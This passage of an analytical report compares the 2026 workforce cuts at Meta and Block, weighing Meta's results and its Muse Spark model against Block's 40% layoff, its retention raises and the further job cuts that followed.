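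But revenue is slow to reflect morale. The second quarter ended 41 days after the layoffs, and the apps and advertising systems that earned that quarter's revenue were mostly built in earlier years. Myspace also had good figures in early 2008, before its decline. Meta's results do rule out an immediate collapse, but Orosz had not predicted one.

Muse Spark, Meta's AI model, is better evidence because it was new. Orosz gives Meta credit for it, and in August he cited an outside ranking that placed it seventh among the world's most capable models, level with xAI's Grok 4.5 and ahead of Google's Gemini. It came from the superintelligence team, and Meta had recruited many of that team's members with the packages that Altman called mercenary. The team had overtaken Google within about a year, at least for the moment, which counts against the idea that teams recruited with money can't execute.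 It had not overtaken Anthropic or OpenAI, so Altman could still claim to be right about his own company. Meta has not said how much the drafted engineers' exercises contributed to the model.

### Block, which made the deep cut

Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, made a cut of the size that Meta's planners had considered for some teams. On 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 employees because AI had changed how a company could work (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*).

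Dorsey defended the size of Block's cut partly by writing that repeated rounds of layoffs are "destructive to morale, to focus, and to the trust" of customers and shareholders (quoted in HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off*). Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, told Estrada (2026), in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, that leaders had weighed one decisive restructuring against a series of smaller ones. She conceded that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term.

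Block's employees were already unsettled before the company announced its 40% cut, which complicates any comparison with Meta. Block had cut more than 1,000 jobs in 2024, and in January 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that morale had taken another hit. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* that up to a tenth of the staff were at risk. The eventual cut was therefore four times the 10% that Block's employees expected, while Meta's 10% cut was smaller than its employees had feared.

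Good work was no better protection at Block. Fortune (2026) reported on a woman who had joined to build AI and lost her job within weeks. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who kept her job, wrote that the only other person left on her immediate team had started three days earlier.

Block also offered large raises to people it kept. Takeda's was 75%, plus a retention bonus, according to Upworthy, which cites Business Insider. She refused and resigned, writing that the offer felt "shameful and dehumanizing" and that she would rather her colleagues had kept their jobs. This is one person's decision, and others presumably took the money. Gift-exchange theory would predict her refusal if she saw the raise as funded by her friends' layoffs.

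Compensation experts disagree about such raises. Ron Seifert of the consultancy Korn Ferry told SHRM, a human-resources association, that even a modest raise can show people they are valued. Jan Hendrik von Ahlen, who runs the recruiting site JobLeads, thought it was counterproductive to tell people they could earn more because their colleagues had gone, and that anyone who got less than others would resent it. Block at least offered raises without waiting for people to resign, so it did not teach employees to threaten to quit to get one.

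Ahuja told critics to "look at the data", and pointed out that gross profit per employee was on course to double to about $2 million in 2026. But that ratio doesn't measure morale. Removing 40% of the staff raises it by 67% even if nothing else changes, and the 18% growth in gross profit that Block was forecasting accounts for nearly all the rest of the increase.

Block's business did hold up. Dorsey said in August that the company was shipping products faster, according to Adams's *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026). Third-quarter gross profit rose by 22%, though 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the jump in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Analysts at the bank Mizuho asked why spending was still rising after such large layoffs, according to The Block's *Block’s spending rise despite 40% workforce cut leaves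 analysts weighing growth prospects* (2026).

On 4 November Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs, in customer operations, risk operations and training content. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an entertainment site's summary of a Business Insider report, gives no total, so the round may have been small. The minimum severance was seven weeks' pay, down from 20 weeks in February. Dorsey had argued that one deep cut would spare employees further rounds, but this round came within nine months of the February cut.

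No staff survey or resignation rate from Block seems to be public, so nobody can say whether its morale fell further than Meta's. Still, Block laid off four times as large a share of its employees as Meta did, and the deep cut didn't bring the security that was supposed to justify it. Meta's employees were suspicious, but they appear to have got through the rest of 2026 without a second company-wide round of layoffs. Shelving the cuts probably did less damage than making them would have. Much of the anger at Meta came from the transfers and the tracking, which went ahead, and a deeper cut in November would have left fewer people to do the same work.
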